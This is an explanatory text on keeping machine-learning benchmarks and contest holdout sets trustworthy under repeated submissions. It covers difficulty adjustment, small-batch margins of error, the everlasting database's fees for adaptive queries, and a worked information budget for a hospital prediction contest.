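Organisers can rerun old models on new questions to correct for differences in difficulty. If 40 models average 60% on the old questions and 57% on the new ones, the new questions are about three points harder for them, and an organiser can adjust a new model's score accordingly. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed group of questions to measure change over time and reporting results on new questions separately. Repeated queries then gradually reveal the fixed questions, so an organiser has to balance fresh questions against scores that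 can be compared over time.

*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids leaked answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet, and it releases new questions every two weeks. Its basic score is the squared error of the forecast probability, so lower is better. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the score on each question is then adjusted for that question's difficulty. If a question's difficulty is 0.25 and the average is 0.15, an error of 0.20 becomes 0.10.

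Frequent updates can also make each edition too small to separate close scores. SWE-rebench tests programming agents on recent software problems, and its January 2026 edition had 48 tasks, according to AI-Radar. The leader solved 52.9% and the next two 51.7%, but with so few tasks the margin of error on one score can be as large as 14 points either way. The organisers have since moved to larger batches. The batch covering March, April and part of May has 110 tasks, which gives a margin of about nine points.

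### Making adaptive submitters pay for new data

Suppose the everlasting database of Woodworth and colleagues, which buys new data with the fees it charges, promises that every answer will be within five points of the true score, with at least 97.5% probability for the whole unlimited sequence. It starts with two samples, S and T, of about 36,500 patients each, and handles a submission as follows:

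1. Score the submission on both samples.
2. If the two scores are within 2.5 points of each other, return the score on S with random noise of at most 1.25 points.
3. If they are further apart, or the samples have reached their maximum number of queries, buy two new samples three times as large and answer from those.

Submitters never see a score on T. While the service keeps answering, they learn only that S and T roughly agree, so their submissions are practically fixed in advance with respect to T. The score on T is therefore within 1.25 points of the true score. Adding the permitted gap of 2.5 points between S and T and the 1.25 points of noise gives the promised five points.

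The service sets its prices in units of the cost of one labelled example. With τ for the promised accuracy, here 0.05, the i-th query costs

96/(τ²i) = 38,400/i

The service charges 384 examples for the hundredth query and about four for the 10,000th. If a query reveals overfitting, the person who submitted it must also cover the part of the new samples that the service can't yet afford. The organiser pays only for the first two samples, about 73,000 examples.

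Suppose the service has answered 10,000 queries without detecting any overfitting and is on its second pair of samples, with about 110,000 patients in each. A submitter with 100 models fixed in advance pays for about 380 examples in total. Another submitter pays for about 5,400 examples to send 1,500 random lists, then submits their majority vote. The vote scores about 52.5% on S and 50% on T, a gap just large enough to make the service replace both samples. The new pair requires about 658,000 examples. The submitter receives an accurate score of about 50% and is charged for about 496,000 of those examples, while the service's savings cover the rest.

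Woodworth and colleagues suggest publishing the old samples as training data, so that poorer teams benefit from data that the adaptive teams paid for. But a submitter can't know the price of an adaptive query beforehand, and the proven limit is high. For 100 adaptive queries, it is about 1.7 billion examples, whereas a fresh sample for each query would take about 166,000 in total. The researchers call their constants pessimistic, and the bill in the example above is far below that limit.

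The price guarantees also cover only submitters who don't build on other people's answers. A newcomer who starts from a published winning entry could have to pay for overfitting that others caused. Woodworth and colleagues offer a second version that limits the price of each query, but it charges more for queries fixed in advance.

### One budget for a whole contest

An organiser can combine a submission limit, a sealed test, fresh data and limited feedback by deciding in advance how much the holdout may give away. Suppose a group of hospitals has 15,000 patients with known outcomes. It uses 10,000 as a live set, seals the other 5,000 and announces these rules:

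- All teams together may send 50 submissions, so ten teams get five each.
- The service answers only whether a submission beats the best so far, starting from a baseline model, by at least one point.
- The live set retires after the fifth yes or the fiftieth submission.
- The organisers then score five finalists once on the sealed set.

Each submission can depend only on which earlier answers were yes, and there are at most four of those. Over 50 rounds, the number of possible submissions is

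C(50,1) + C(50,2) + C(50,3) + C(50,4) + C(50,5) = 2,369,935

where C(50,j) is the number of ways to choose j rounds out of 50. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them, gives a 95% margin of

√( ln(2 × 2,369,935 / 0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) = 0.030

or three points. This holds even if the teams share every answer or one team controls all the accounts. The table compares other rules for the same 50 submissions.

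| Feedback during the contest | Margin on the live set, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Yes or no, retiring the set after the first yes | 1.9 |
| Yes or no, retiring the set after the fifth yes | 3.0 |
| Yes or no, without a limit on yes answers | 4.4 |
| Exact accuracy | 15.1 |

Renggli and colleagues offer the rule in the second row as an option. It does not reduce precision, because every answer before the first yes is no, so each round has only one possible submission. However, a test set may need replacing after a few rounds.

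On the sealed set, the margin for the five finalists is 2.3 points. Both margins hold simultaneously with at least 90% probability. The drawback is that teams get very little feedback, because each receives only five answers and the answer for a half-point improvement is "no".

For the next contest, Cioppa and colleagues suggest that the organisers publish the old live set with its outcomes, use the old sealed set for live answers and collect a new sealed set. The old sealed set has 5,000 patients, so the organisers would need 5,000 new ones to keep the live set at 10,000. They would need another 5,000 for the new sealed set, making 10,000 new patients for each contest.

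The old sealed set starts with less than a full budget because the final results have already revealed some information about it. Five exact scores on 5,000 patients can reveal up to 61 bits, about three times the 21 bits that the live set could reveal in 50 rounds. If the organisers plan to reuse the patients' data, they could publish only the order of the five finalists, which reveals about seven bits if there are no ties.
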